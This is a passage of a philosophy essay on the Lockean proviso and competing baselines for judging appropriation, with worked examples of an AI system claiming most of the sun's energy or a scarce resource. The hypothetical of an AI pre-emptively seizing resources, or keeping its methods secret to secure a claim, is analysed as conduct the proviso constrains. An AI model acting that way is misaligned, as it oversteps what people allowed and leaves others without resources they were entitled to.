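# The Lockean Proviso and the Appropriation of Unowned Resources by Artificial Agents

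## Original appropriation and the "enough and as good" condition

The Lockean proviso is a condition on acquiring something that nobody owns yet. The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that a person who works on something in its natural state makes it his property, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Philosophers have debated the phrase ever since, and Widerquist's *Lockean Theories of Property* (2010) lists intellectual property, territorial rights and bioengineering among the fields to which they have applied it.

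The condition would be unusually hard to apply to an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals by its own actions. Suppose such a system builds solar collectors out of asteroid rock and keeps adding to them until it captures most of the energy the sun gives off. It attacks nobody, and it takes only light and rock that nobody owned and nobody else could yet use. People who reach space later find that almost all of the energy has an owner, and the question is whether the system has wronged them. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can own anything; a reader who thinks it cannot may substitute the company or state that runs it.

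### What an owner has, and how ownership starts

Ownership consists of several rights. Bas van der Vossen's *Property and Business* sorts them with a scheme from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. A car's owner has a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, a power to sell it or give it away, and an immunity against losing it by someone else's decision. Legal systems often grant only some of these rights. The owner of a nature reserve may have no liberty to build on it, and a government may keep the power to buy land compulsorily. Most theorists treat the right to exclude as the most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), and it is the one that affects other people most. The solar collector needs only a liberty in order to run on sunlight. Latecomers would object to the claim, which permanently obliges them to leave its collectors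 in place, whatever use they might have made of the light.

Original appropriation is the act of making an unowned thing one's own. Most property is instead acquired by purchase or gift, with the earlier owner's agreement. This changes little for everyone else, since people who had to keep off the seller's field must now keep off the buyer's. Theft violates a right that somebody already holds. Original appropriation involves no earlier owner who could agree or complain, but it imposes a new duty on people who were free to use the thing, without asking them. G. A. Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation* that this problem comes before any problem about fair exchange, since nobody can transfer private property until somebody has formed it.

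Locke sought to justify full title to property without any agreement. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, the best-known natural lawyers before him, had traced property to a spoken or tacit agreement. Immanuel Kant, a century after Locke, allowed a person to take first, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the title stays provisional until a civil order that is fair to everyone ratifies it.

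### Locke's argument from labour

Locke begins with the belief that God gave the earth to mankind in common. If that meant full joint ownership, any co-owner could veto appropriation and Locke's argument would fail, so Widerquist infers that Locke must have meant something weaker. Locke himself argues against the veto on the ground that a man who needed the consent of all mankind before eating an acorn would starve despite the plenty around him. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people can have a right to eat without having a right to exclude others. Gopal Sreenivasan, another interpreter of Locke, replies that the starvation argument shows only that there must be some way of taking without consent, and that Locke justifies it on other grounds.

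Locke bases original appropriation on labour. He holds that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", and therefore in the work of his own hands. When he works on a thing in its natural state, he mixes that labour with it. Nobody else has any right to the labour, so nobody else may take the thing that now contains it. Locke argues that acorns become the gatherer's when he picks them up, rather than when he brings them home, boils them, eats them or digests them. Drawing water into a pitcher and chasing a hare also count as labour. Locke extends the principle to "the Grass my Horse has bit" and the turf that a servant has cut, both of which become the master's. C. B. Macpherson, a critic of Locke, took the servant as proof that Locke let one man acquire property through another's work. A company could rely on the same passage to claim what its machines gather.

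Philosophers now call the premise self-ownership, the moral right of an agent to control its own person and powers as an owner controls a thing. It supports the conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. Peter Vallentyne, writing in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), accepts that people can acquire natural resources but derives this from a separate moral power. He argues that people could fully own themselves even if natural resources stayed in common forever.

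Locke's claim that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them has met strong objections. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars has mixed his labour with the patch, the planet or the universe. He also asked whether someone who pours a can of his own tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely loses the juice. Smith (2015), in *John Locke*, finds the Mars question silly, because Locke gives the labourer only as much land as he tills and can use. Smith adds that this limit was the attraction of a labour theory when explorers planted a flag and claimed a continent for their king. His reply answers the astronaut example but is weaker against the tomato juice, which van der Vossen takes to show that mixing is not sufficient for ownership. Van der Vossen also doubts that mixing is necessary,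 since a salvor can acquire sunken treasure by finding it with a remote camera.

Locke also argues from the value that labour adds. He attributes nine tenths of the earth's useful products to labour, then raises the figure to ninety-nine hundredths. Widerquist notes that many writers have replied that this would earn the labourer only the added value, not the raw resource. On that view, the solar system's new owner has a good claim to its solar collectors but a much weaker claim to the sunlight.

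### Spoilage and money

Locke expected the objection that anyone could then take as much as he liked. He answered with a limit on spoilage. A person may take as much as he can use before it goes bad, and anything beyond that belongs to others, because "Nothing was made by God for Man to spoil or destroy." A man who lets fruit rot in his store has invaded his neighbour's share, and if he lets grass rot on his land, anyone else may take the land even though he has fenced it.

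In the early ages that Locke describes, holdings stayed small without anyone having to police them because, he writes, "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all", and no man could consume more than a small part. He imagines an island with a hundred families and land enough for a hundred thousand times as many, but nothing durable and scarce enough to serve as money. Nobody there would have reason to enclose more than his household needed.

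Money lets people accumulate wealth without breaking Locke's rule against waste. A man who swaps plums that would rot within a week for nuts that last a year wastes nothing, and neither does one who swaps the nuts for a piece of metal whose colour he likes. He may keep as much metal as he likes, because the rule forbids only letting useful things perish in one's possession. Locke adds that by using money people have tacitly agreed to unequal possession of the earth. Few of his readers have found this argument from tacit agreement convincing. A. John Simmons is among those who think the agreement is far too weak to justify the inequality that followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*.

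An artificial agent could escape the limit even without money. Locke's two limits depended on facts about human beings, who can do only so much work and want only so much food. Machines can build more machines, and a system with an open-ended goal, such as running ever more computation, can use every additional watt, so nothing it takes need spoil. If anything, the argument from waste supports its taking more, because uncollected sunlight benefits nobody.

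### What the condition adds

Locke explains the phrase "enough and as good" by arguing that whoever leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". His example is a man who takes a long drink from a river, which does no injury to another who has the whole river left. He thinks the same is true of land, so long as there is plenty of it.

Locke's example of a man drinking from a river helps explain how appropriation can impose duties on others. They have a duty not to take the water from his cup, but while the river runs they lose nothing they could reasonably want back, so he does not need their consent. A single spacecraft collecting sunlight likewise leaves plenty for others, but a system able to capture most of the sun's output could leave them without enough.

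Locke also argues, without always separating this from his first argument, that takings do no harm because enclosed and cultivated land yields at least ten times what it would yield lying in common. A man who lives as well from ten enclosed acres as he could have lived from a hundred wild ones may therefore "be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". This is true only if he stops at ten. If he encloses all hundred and has a use for everything they produce, he gives nothing back unless he sells or shares the produce. Macpherson took Locke to mean that this is enough, because enclosed land produces so much more that people with no land left to claim are still better placed to earn a living. Rival readings of the condition disagree, among other things, about whether extra output or a payment can substitute for the resource itself.

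Judging what is "as good" also takes knowledge, and one party may have far more of it than the rest. Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, observes that before anyone knew about iron, the ore in a mountain was not a resource. She imagines a geologist who finds oil under some farms. The discovery makes a previously fair division of land unfair, and the geologist caused this by choosing where to look. Varden objects that people's property then depends on the choices of whoever does the research, although the condition was supposed to bind everyone equally. A first mover, the party able to take a class of unowned resources before others can, might well be ahead in science too. It could take rock that everyone else considers worthless and, judged by the best knowledge its neighbours had, leave them as well off as before.

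### Necessary, or only sufficient?

Locke may not have meant "enough and as good" as a limit. The traditional reading treats it as a necessary condition, so a taker who fails to leave enough and as good gets no title. Waldron reads it as a sufficient condition, so leaving enough and as good guarantees a sound title, but failing to do so does not necessarily rule one out.

Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds compelling Waldron's case against reading "enough and as good" as a necessary condition. The grammar supports Waldron, since "this is so, at least where that is so" normally means "if that, then this". Only four paragraphs after the phrase, Locke asks how much a person may engross, as though for the first time, and answers with spoilage alone. If there were too little food to leave enough for everyone, a necessary condition would also forbid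 anyone to eat, yet Locke thinks that each person's first duty is to preserve himself. John Sanders makes the related argument that a person who had to leave enough land for every future generation could take hardly any.

Most scholars remain unpersuaded. Locke repeats the phrase several times, and Widerquist notes that he surrounds it with words such as "injury" and "prejudice", which would be odd if he were only describing how much room the world once had. Sreenivasan argues that without the condition Locke has nothing to replace everyone's consent. The passage on English commons supports the same reading. Locke says that nobody may enclose part of a common without the agreement of his fellow commoners, first because the law forbids it, and "besides" because what remained would not be as good to the rest as the whole had been. He would hardly have added the second reason if he thought a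 shortage never counted against the taker.

Matthew Kramer has raised a different objection, that leaving enough and as good is not even sufficient to ensure that nobody is injured. A hunter who shoots a rhinoceros may leave plenty for anyone else who wants to shoot one, but a neighbour who believes that rhinoceroses are sacred, and wanted them all left in the wild, has still lost something. The condition guarantees that nobody is injured only if nobody values leaving the whole stock alone, and some people might feel about the asteroids as the neighbour does about the rhinoceroses.

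Layman agrees with Waldron that large holdings need not violate anyone's rights, but he thinks Locke still had an objection to them. Natural law aims at "preservation" in both a material sense (food and shelter) and a moral sense (freedom from the arbitrary power of others). Once owners have taken everything, most people may eat better than before but live at someone else's discretion. On Layman's reading, the remedy is a duty to set up a civil authority that can secure both kinds of preservation for everyone.

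In the solar case, the traditional reader denies the system title to whatever it took beyond the point where enough and as good remained. Waldron would let the title stand, subject to the spoilage limit and a right of charity, under which people in desperate need may draw on the property of others. Layman would also let it stand, and then require a government over it.

Waldron is probably right about Locke's wording, but the traditional reading makes the better argument. Almost any account of labour can justify the new duty when plenty remains, because the duty is then slight, but labour-mixing alone is too weak to justify the real loss to other people when little remains. Widerquist takes much the same view, that if Locke did not intend a limit, perhaps he should have. A few libertarians, including Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson, reject any such limit. They argue that nobody has a positive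 right to resources, so taking everything violates nobody's rights. Their opponents reply that it still interferes with everyone who could have used those resources. Nozick, who named the Lockean proviso, sides with the opponents on this and assumes that any adequate theory of acquisition will contain a similar limit.

### A constraint on taking

The condition is a constraint on what an agent may do, not a goal for it to promote. *Nozick on rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, illustrates the difference with a sheriff who could save ten innocent people by executing one. If the sheriff's goal were to minimize innocent deaths, he should carry out the execution. If the right not to be killed constrains his conduct, he may not, and must look for another way to save the ten.

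The proviso is a constraint on what each agent may take. An agent that takes nothing complies with it fully, however poor its neighbours are, though it may owe them help for other reasons. An agent also may not take too much in order to stop a rival from taking still more. A system that treated "enough and as good for everyone" as an outcome to maximise might conclude that it ought to seize the asteroid belt before somebody less generous did, but a constraint does not permit this, even if the rival is likely to violate it.

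For the same reason, the condition does not limit how unequal people may become. Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Other people may need the drug badly, but he has not deprived them of anything, because they can get the same chemicals as easily as he did. By contrast, someone who appropriates the only water hole in a desert does deprive others of something. An AI company that grew rich as the researcher did would satisfy the condition, however large its fortune.

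Nozick applies the proviso to purchases as well as to original appropriation. A person who may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world also may not appropriate some of it and buy the rest, even from sellers with valid titles. Nozick expected this almost never to happen, because the price of the remaining supply rises as the buyer's share grows. But a system that gained control of most of the sun's energy by buying collectors one at a time could not justify the result just by showing that each purchase was valid.

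## Worse off than what: the choice of baseline

Nozick's version of the proviso forbids appropriations that make other people worse off, but nobody can apply that rule without a baseline for comparison. Nozick asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?", and admitted that fixing the baseline needed more work than he could give it.

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, imagines someone who encloses a beach that everybody used to share. There are four main candidates for what the other bathers would otherwise have had:

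- Common use: the beach stays open to everyone.
- Rival appropriation: somebody else encloses the beach first, perhaps the very person who is now complaining.
- Agreement: all the bathers decide together what to do with the beach and how to share any proceeds.
- Nonexistence: the person who enclosed the beach never existed, and the rest of the world stays as close as possible to the way it is.

One also has to decide what to measure, since people can gain income while losing freedom. Cohen counts only goods for the sake of argument, which is enough to show how much depends on the baseline.

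### Nozick's choice of common use

Nozick compares people's situation with their situation under common use. He asks whether people who may no longer use a thing are worse off for having lost that liberty. He deliberately ignores the loss of chances to appropriate things for oneself, and a seller's loss of customers to a new competitor who has appropriated the same materials.

An owner can satisfy Nozick's proviso while charging for what used to be free. In Cohen's example, the new owner of a beach picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If all the bathers prefer a clean beach at that price to a dirty one for free, the enclosure satisfies the proviso.

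Nozick's medical researcher satisfies the proviso even if he refuses to sell his drug. Patients may die without it, but they would also have died if he had never used the chemicals to make it. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who eats ordinary food to keep up his strength. The surgeon's meals do not make his patients worse off, whatever he charges them. Someone who bought the researcher's entire stock would not violate the proviso either.

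Nozick thinks a discovery is a harder case than an invention. In his example, someone finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, learns that it treats a disease, and takes all of it. Nobody else would have stumbled on it, so at first nobody has lost anything. Over time, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found it, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might then shrink, so that he could not, for example, leave the whole supply to his heirs. Similarly, Nozick thinks that people who independently invent something already patented should be free to use it, and that a patent should expire after roughly the time others would have needed to invent the same thing. He concedes that this time is hard to estimate, because people who know of an invention rarely try to reinvent it.

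### Single acts and whole systems

Nozick states the proviso as a test of each appropriation. But when he turns to people who have nothing left to appropriate, he asks whether they are worse off because of "a system allowing appropriation and permanent property". He answers with the familiar arguments that private property puts resources in the hands of people who can use them productively, lets someone try a new idea without first persuading a committee, and gives unpopular people a choice of employers. He later describes the baseline as so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that people would fall below it only in a catastrophe or a case like the desert water hole.

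The two tests can give opposite results. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, describes a farmer who appropriates a field and grows peanuts on it. Her neighbour used to enjoy the field and is allergic to peanuts, so this appropriation only harms the neighbour. Yet the neighbour is much better off than she would be in a world without property, because other farmers own land and grow food that she can eat. If Nozick is judging the system of property as a whole, she has no complaint.

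The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* calls the appeal to systems "inappropriate" for a theory like Nozick's, which is about acts. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, explains that the theory is purely procedural, meaning that a distribution is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Nozick uses this principle to defend the earnings of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who collects 25 cents from each of a million willing fans. He argues that the resulting inequality is just because each payment was. Since Nozick does not let the overall result count against just steps, he cannot easily use it to excuse an unjust one.

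Spafford considers a reply on Nozick's behalf. Cutting open a patient's chest is justified only by what the whole operation achieves, so perhaps the whole system of property can justify a single appropriation. But suppose a nurse slips a small metal ball into the patient's chest during the operation. The nurse has wronged the patient, even though the patient is still better off than she would have been without surgery. The relevant comparison is with the same operation without the ball. Likewise, one should compare the peanut farmer's appropriation with a world in which everyone else's property remains and hers does not.

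This argument seems right, and it removes an easy defence for a very large owner. A company whose machines had taken most of the available energy would have to show that people were no worse off because of what it took. Even if people lived far better than they would in a world without property, that would show only that property in general had been good for them.

### Cohen's two farmers

Cohen argues that common use is too lenient a baseline even for a single act. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off land that neither owns. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it and B gets *n*, and neither obstructs the other. A then takes all the land, or so much that B cannot live on the rest. He offers B a wage of *n + p* bushels, where *p* is zero or more, and B has to accept. Output rises because A is a good organiser, and A now gets *m + q* bushels, where *q* is greater than *p*.

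Cohen compares this with what would have happened if the land had stayed in common use, and if B had taken it. The last column replaces his letters with illustrative numbers: *m* and *n* are 10, *p* is 1, *q* is 6, *r* is 2 and *s* is 8.

| Situation | A gets | B gets | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A appropriates the land (what actually happens) | *m + q* | *n + p* | 16, 11 |
| The land stays in common use | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |
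| B appropriates it and organises as well as A | *m + p* | *n + q* | 11, 16 |
| B appropriates it and organises better than A | *m + q + r* | *n + p + s* | 18, 19 |
| B appropriates it and cannot raise output | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |

A satisfies Nozick's proviso, because B has 11 bushels and would have had 10 under common use. But if B is as good an organiser as A, he would have had 16 bushels if he had taken the land himself. He is five bushels short of that only because A moved first. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". B may even have held back out of consideration for A.

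If B is the better organiser, both would have more wheat with B in charge. Under Nozick's proviso, A still owns the land and may refuse to give it up, even though this makes them both poorer. Cohen then supposes that only B can organise. A takes the land, B designs the division of labour that raises output, and A pays B the same 11 bushels for doing it. A's appropriation still satisfies the proviso, and he keeps most of the gain although he has added nothing to production.

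In the table's last row, B could not have raised output, so he cannot base a complaint on what he would have done with the land. Cohen thinks the answer then depends on whether the land was unowned or jointly owned at the start. If two people jointly own a house, one cannot wall off a third of it for himself, even if he leaves the other with more than her share was worth. If the land was jointly owned, B could withhold consent and bargain for more than 11 bushels. Cohen gives no figure, but if they split the gain from organised farming evenly, each would get 13.5. B's 11 bushels are one more than he would have had under common use, five fewer than if he had got there first, and 2.5 fewer than under an even bargain.

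Cohen accepts that his objection counts against almost any economic system, because somebody would have done better under some other reasonable arrangement. He excludes arbitrary alternatives, such as making everyone the slave of the tallest person, but he still expects socialism to violate the proviso as surely as capitalism does. He concludes that philosophers should stop using the proviso to judge economic systems, and suggests John Rawls's difference principle as one replacement. That principle requires that the worst-off people in a society do at least as well as the worst-off people would under any alternative.

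### Libertarian replies

Nozick's text contains a partial answer to Cohen. Nozick does not count a lost opportunity to appropriate as making someone worse off, and this excludes the 16 bushels that B might have had. A libertarian could add that A would have had the same complaint if B had been quicker, so the objection counts against whoever takes the land, even when both gain. This is a good reason not to give B a veto, but it does not explain why A should keep six of the seven extra bushels.

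Other replies attack joint ownership. Rothbard, quoted in a Mises Wire discussion of Cohen, argues that nobody owned the land before the first homesteader because nobody had used or controlled it. Nozick similarly says that believers in collective property must explain how a group came to own its territory and why people living elsewhere have no share in it. Cohen himself admits that joint ownership is hard to reconcile with self-ownership, because people who need everyone's permission to use any part of the world can do almost nothing with their own powers.

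These replies weaken the agreement baseline but do not establish Nozick's. Cohen objects that Nozick needs the world to have begun "up for grabs" but never argues that it did. Even if Rothbard is right that nobody owned the land beforehand, it does not follow that the first user gets a permanent title to all of it.

Libertarians also argue that common use would leave people with less than Cohen supposes. David Schmidtz has stressed that appropriation can preserve things that open access would destroy. Spafford illustrates the point with a pond that people would soon empty if anyone could fish there. Most of them do better buying fish from an owner for years than eating free fish for a few weeks. This is a strong argument for giving the pond an owner but a weaker one for any particular owner, because a rival could have preserved the fish just as well.

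### A world without the appropriator

Spafford prefers to compare people's situation with the closest possible world in which the appropriator never existed. He thinks this identifies who is responsible for a loss. Suppose one person pours a bucket of sand into someone's house while another watches and does not help clean it up. The householder would have been better off if either had acted differently. But if the onlooker had never existed, the sand would still be there, so the onlooker is not responsible for the loss.

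A simpler baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Spafford rejects it because of another example. Somebody puts a man in a doorway against his will, a fire starts, and the man stays there, blocking the exit. He has done nothing, yet he is responsible for the injuries of the person trapped inside, who could have walked out if the man had not existed. Engineers face a similar choice of baseline when they train AI systems to avoid side effects.

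Spafford's one amendment is that the comparison world must keep any benefits the appropriator provided earlier. Someone who once swept windblown sand out of a house may not later pour in a bucketful on the grounds that the householder is no worse off overall. Likewise, an AI system that had cured several diseases could not count those cures in its favour when it later claimed a resource that other people needed.

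Spafford also applies the proviso to compliance with the owner's claims rather than to the appropriation itself. In *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, the book that contains the chapter, he argues that appropriation in itself changes only people's rights and duties. A new duty has no physical effect, so on a literal reading no appropriation would ever harm anyone. He therefore asks how people would fare if everyone fully complied with the owner's claims and with the rest of morality. Using expected compliance instead would be a poor test. If the first arrival on a planet claimed all of it, and everyone who came later was sure to ignore her, her claim would not make them worse off and so would be valid only because nobody respected it.

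Full compliance makes the proviso much stricter. Cohen's farmer A would probably fail it, because nothing in his title to the land obliges him to offer B a job. Spafford goes further and requires that nobody be worse off however the owner chooses to waive her rights. He imagines an explorer who claims a waterfall where a hiker would like to swim every morning. The hiker does not know that her sunscreen would permanently spoil the only drinking water, so keeping her out altogether leaves her better off. But the explorer's claim still fails, because the explorer could let her swim once and never again, which would leave her with spoiled water and no more swims.

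Spafford concludes that, on this view, people own themselves and practically nothing else. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject his condition about waiving rights. They could reject it and still accept the nonexistence baseline, because his argument about responsibility does not depend on that condition.

### One energy source, four comparisons

Suppose an AI system designs solar collectors that work closer to the sun than anyone else's equipment could survive. They catch light that would otherwise have left the solar system. The system permanently claims all of this light and sells some of the power to people on Earth, who become slightly richer.

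If the light had stayed open to common use, nobody else could have used it. People have lost nothing and gained some power, so the appropriation satisfies the proviso, and it would do so even if the system sold them nothing. But if human engineers would have reached the same region after thirty years, a permanent claim would make people worse off from then on. Nozick's treatment of the remote medical substance suggests that the system's rights should shrink at about that time.

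The comparison with a rival depends on which rival one chooses. There is no rival today, and people are in the same position as farmer B when he cannot raise output. If another company would have built such collectors five years later and sold the power at half the price, people are worse off. If the likeliest rival would have kept all the power for itself, they are better off. A first mover can usually point to a worse rival and its critics to a better one, so this baseline is of little use without good evidence about who would have come next.

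The appropriation fails under the agreement baseline unless the system pays people roughly what they could have bargained for. They could have withheld their consent until the system offered them a share, even though they contributed nothing to the collectors. Rothbard would object that this gives them a veto over something they have never used and cannot reach.

The nonexistence baseline at first gives the same result as common use. Spafford says that a claim to fruit does not make a person worse off if they could not have reached the fruit anyway, and the same is true of this light. The two baselines give different results if people learn to build such collectors only by studying the system's own after it has claimed the light. The claim then makes them worse off than if the light had stayed in common use, because they could have used what they learned to collect it. It does not make them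 worse off than if the system had never existed, because then they would never have learned to build collectors. Spafford's amendment does not change this, because it preserves only benefits that the system had provided before it made its claim. People would have a complaint if the system had published its designs before claiming the light, so the test gives an appropriator a reason to keep its methods secret.

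Under Spafford's full-compliance condition, the system's owners cannot excuse their claim by saying that another laboratory would soon have built the same thing and taken the same light. That laboratory would have been subject to the same proviso, so if its claim would also have made people worse off, it would not have made the claim had it complied with morality.

Much of the disagreement arises because the claim is permanent. If the system's rights ended as soon as anybody else could have reached the light, the appropriation would satisfy the proviso under the common use, rival appropriation and nonexistence baselines. People could still object under the agreement baseline, because they would have had a say from the beginning in what happened to the light.

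## How much must be left, or paid for

People can agree on a baseline and still disagree about how much an appropriator owes others. Someone who accepts common use as the baseline might think an appropriator need only leave others as well off as they were, or that others should also share in the gain. Philosophers have defended six positions on the amount, ranging from no limit on taking to a ban on appropriating anything until everyone else agrees.

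An example with invented numbers helps to compare them. Ten agents find 100 units of an unowned resource. One of them, which might be a person with machines or an artificial agent, has better equipment and gets 3 units of welfare from each unit of the resource it holds. The other nine get 1. While the resource stays in common use, each of the ten gets only 4 units of welfare in total, because nobody improves resources that others are free to take. An adequate life requires 6 units of welfare.

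### No limit, or nobody worse off

Rothbard, Narveson and, in a 2005 article, Edward Feser held that people may appropriate as much as they like. On this view the productive agent may take all 100 units and enjoy 300 units of welfare while the other nine get nothing. Kogelmann and Ogden (2018), in *Enough and as Good*, quote one of Rothbard's reasons, that nobody can measure or know whether others are worse off. They also cite John Sanders, who calls the proviso self-defeating because it is meant to give people opportunities to acquire property, yet abolishing it would give the first people to work the land more to acquire.

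The main objection is that no human being made natural resources, so arriving first is a poor reason for getting all the benefit from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* adds that if one person owned the whole world, everyone else would need that person's permission to do anything, since every action takes up space. They would still own themselves but would be trespassing wherever they stood, and trespassers may forfeit some of their rights. Rothbard's point about measurement does not answer this objection. Small losses are hard to measure, but it is clear without precise measurement that nine agents with nothing have lost something.

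Feser has since moved away from this position. His 2005 article already accepted Eric Mack's rule about how owners may use their property. In *Classical Natural Law Theory, Property Rights, and Taxation* (2010), Feser defends a property right too weak to support laissez-faire. He imagines someone who legally buys all the land and businesses in a region, so that nobody there can work for anyone else. Feser thinks this owner would be treating his workers unjustly if he paid them only subsistence wages, even though they had consented. He calls the example cartoonish and says real conditions are almost never close to it.

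Under the Nozickian proviso, the nine must each keep the 4 units of welfare that they had under common use. That takes 36 units of the resource, so the productive agent may take the other 64, which raises its welfare from 4 to 192. One argument for this reading is that people who have lost nothing seem to have little to complain about. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, objects, much as Cohen did with his two farmers, that there is little reason for the first taker to keep all of the gain.

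### Enough for an adequate life

The sufficiency proviso requires that everyone have enough to reach some adequate level. Different defenders set this level at bare subsistence, a life worth living or a minimally decent life. In the example, the nine need 54 units to reach 6 each, so the productive agent may take the remaining 46 and get 138 from them.

The sufficiency proviso is stricter than the Nozickian one here because the resource is scarce. Common use leaves everyone below the adequate level, so the sufficiency proviso requires the appropriator to leave others better off than they were. Suppose instead that common use gave each agent 9. The Nozickian proviso would then reserve 81 units for the nine and let the productive agent take only 19. The sufficiency proviso would still let it take 46, because the nine could each fall to 6 and still have enough. The two provisos allow the same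 amount when common use leaves people exactly at the adequate level.

The sufficiency proviso offers weak protection where resources are plentiful. Vallentyne imagines a world with enough natural resources to give everyone a fabulous life. The proviso would permit one person to become richer still by taking so much that everyone else is left with only minimally adequate prospects.

The reading has three well-known defenders, who apply it to different things. Simmons uses it to limit acts of appropriation. Loren Lomasky thinks that people in need have a positive right to welfare, separate from the rules about acquiring property. Fabian Wendt applies the proviso to the practice of private property as a whole, and he summarises his argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*. He argues that there should be private property because people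 have projects, such as a career or a family, and almost every project requires resources that a person can count on keeping. But someone with too few resources cannot pursue projects either, so anyone who defends property on this ground has the same reason to want everyone to have enough.

Wendt's requirement can be met even if nothing is left to appropriate, because a person may get enough through wages, trade or gifts. A guaranteed basic income would be one way to ensure this. Wendt holds that property rules must provide everyone with enough only if they can do so without defeating the purpose of having property, and he admits that people will disagree about when that purpose would be defeated. *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property* (Wendt 2022) uses the same reasoning to reach a weaker form of self-ownership than most libertarians accept.

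Morozov (2024), in *Why the sufficiency proviso is not enough*, argues that Wendt's premises support equality rather than sufficiency. The value of projects is a reason to provide for everyone only if everyone's projects matter equally. In that case, a person who has just enough can ask why she should have less for her projects than the richest people have for theirs. Morozov borrows six objections to inequality from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, several of which apply even when nobody is poor. For example, richer people can dominate politics, or hold expensive resources and impose bad terms on anyone who needs them.

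Morozov also considers how Wendt might justify stopping at "enough". Wendt could say that inequality makes the economy more productive and so helps the poorest. That would be a reason to raise the poorest as far as possible, which Wendt does not propose. He could say that the rich deserve more, but his proviso ignores whether people are responsible for their poverty, and he counts that as a merit. Or he could say that justly acquired holdings deserve as little interference as possible, but then the history of each holding matters, and every history begins with someone taking natural resources that nobody made. Morozov thinks that only an equal division can justify that first step. He suggests combining an egalitarian limit on appropriation with a guarantee that everyone has enough.

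Equal concern does not always require equal amounts. A hospital that cares equally about all its patients gives most of its attention to the sickest, and Wendt could say that claims on resources likewise lapse once a person has enough. This reply suits produced wealth better than a fixed stock of unowned things, where every unit one agent takes is one the others could have used. Wendt also argues against equal division by citing Lomasky's point that each person has special reason to keep resources for her own projects. Morozov answers that this would count against any redistribution, including the kind Wendt supports. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* concludes, on other grounds, that Wendt's argument does not establish even a minimum.

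### Equal shares and equal opportunities

Under the equal-share proviso, the productive agent may take 10 of the 100 units without paying, which gives it 30 units of welfare and leaves each of the others enough for 10. The proviso's best-known defenders are the American economist Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), and the philosopher Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). In a passage that Kogelmann and Ogden quote, Steiner says that each person has an equal original right to unowned things, so someone who mixes labour with more than an equal share gives up his title to the extra labour, much as someone who pours tomato juice into the sea, in Nozick's example, may just lose the juice.

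The argument for equal shares is that nobody made natural resources, so nobody has a better initial claim to them than anyone else. It does not assume that people deserve equal wealth, and once everyone has a share, one person may grow rich from it while another wastes it. The shares must be equal in market value, so ten acres of good soil may be worth as much as a thousand acres of desert. The size of each share also depends on the number of claimants, which would be hard to settle if artificial agents could copy themselves.

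Vallentyne objects that equal shares can still leave some people with miserable lives. Suppose one of the nine has a severe disability and gets only 0.2 units of welfare from each unit of the resource. Her 10 units of the resource give her 2 units of welfare, far below the adequate level, and she has no claim to more under the equal-share proviso.

Michael Otsuka's equal-opportunity proviso is meant to correct this. It requires an appropriator to leave everyone else an opportunity for well-being as good as its own. In the original example, if the productive agent takes *x* units, its welfare is 3*x* and each of the others gets (100 − *x*)/9. These are equal at about 10.7 when *x* is 100/28, or about 3.6, so the agent that uses the resource best gets the least of it. In Otsuka's example of an unowned island, a person whose body or mind would leave her worse off under an equal division, through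 no fault of her own, has a claim to a larger share.

The same feature can require the others to give up a great deal. If one of the nine gets 0.2 per unit, equality requires giving her 37.5 units, and everyone ends up with 7.5. If she gets only 0.02, she needs about 86 units, and everyone has about 1.7, which is less than they had under common use. Morozov reports a similar objection from Wendt. In a war-devastated society where half the people have severe disabilities, equalising opportunities would give them so much that the able-bodied half could live only by working for them. Morozov points out that the objection does not affect Steiner, and that Otsuka's followers could put the ability to pursue projects first and equalise opportunities only once everyone has it.

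### Asking first

On a joint-ownership view, the amount that must be left or paid for is whatever the owners agree to. The strictest form, which Vallentyne calls crazy, forbids anyone even to use a natural resource without collective consent. A milder form, which he attributes to James Grunebaum, requires consent only for appropriating resources, not for using them. A person may then pick apples without consent, but anyone else may take the apples that person has picked.

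Joint ownership is attractive because it gives everyone a say before they acquire a new duty. In the example, the ten could agree to let the productive agent work all 100 units and divide the 300 units of welfare equally, so that each got 30 instead of 4. But any of them could refuse in order to get a larger share. A majority rule would prevent this, but six agents could then approve an appropriation, divide the proceeds among themselves and leave the other four with nothing.

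Vallentyne objects to requiring consent, even in the milder form, because asking everyone is usually difficult or impossible, and asking anyone seems unnecessary if one takes no more than a fair share. These are good reasons to allow small takings without consent, but they are less persuasive when someone who could easily contact everyone wants to take nearly everything.

### Paying instead of leaving

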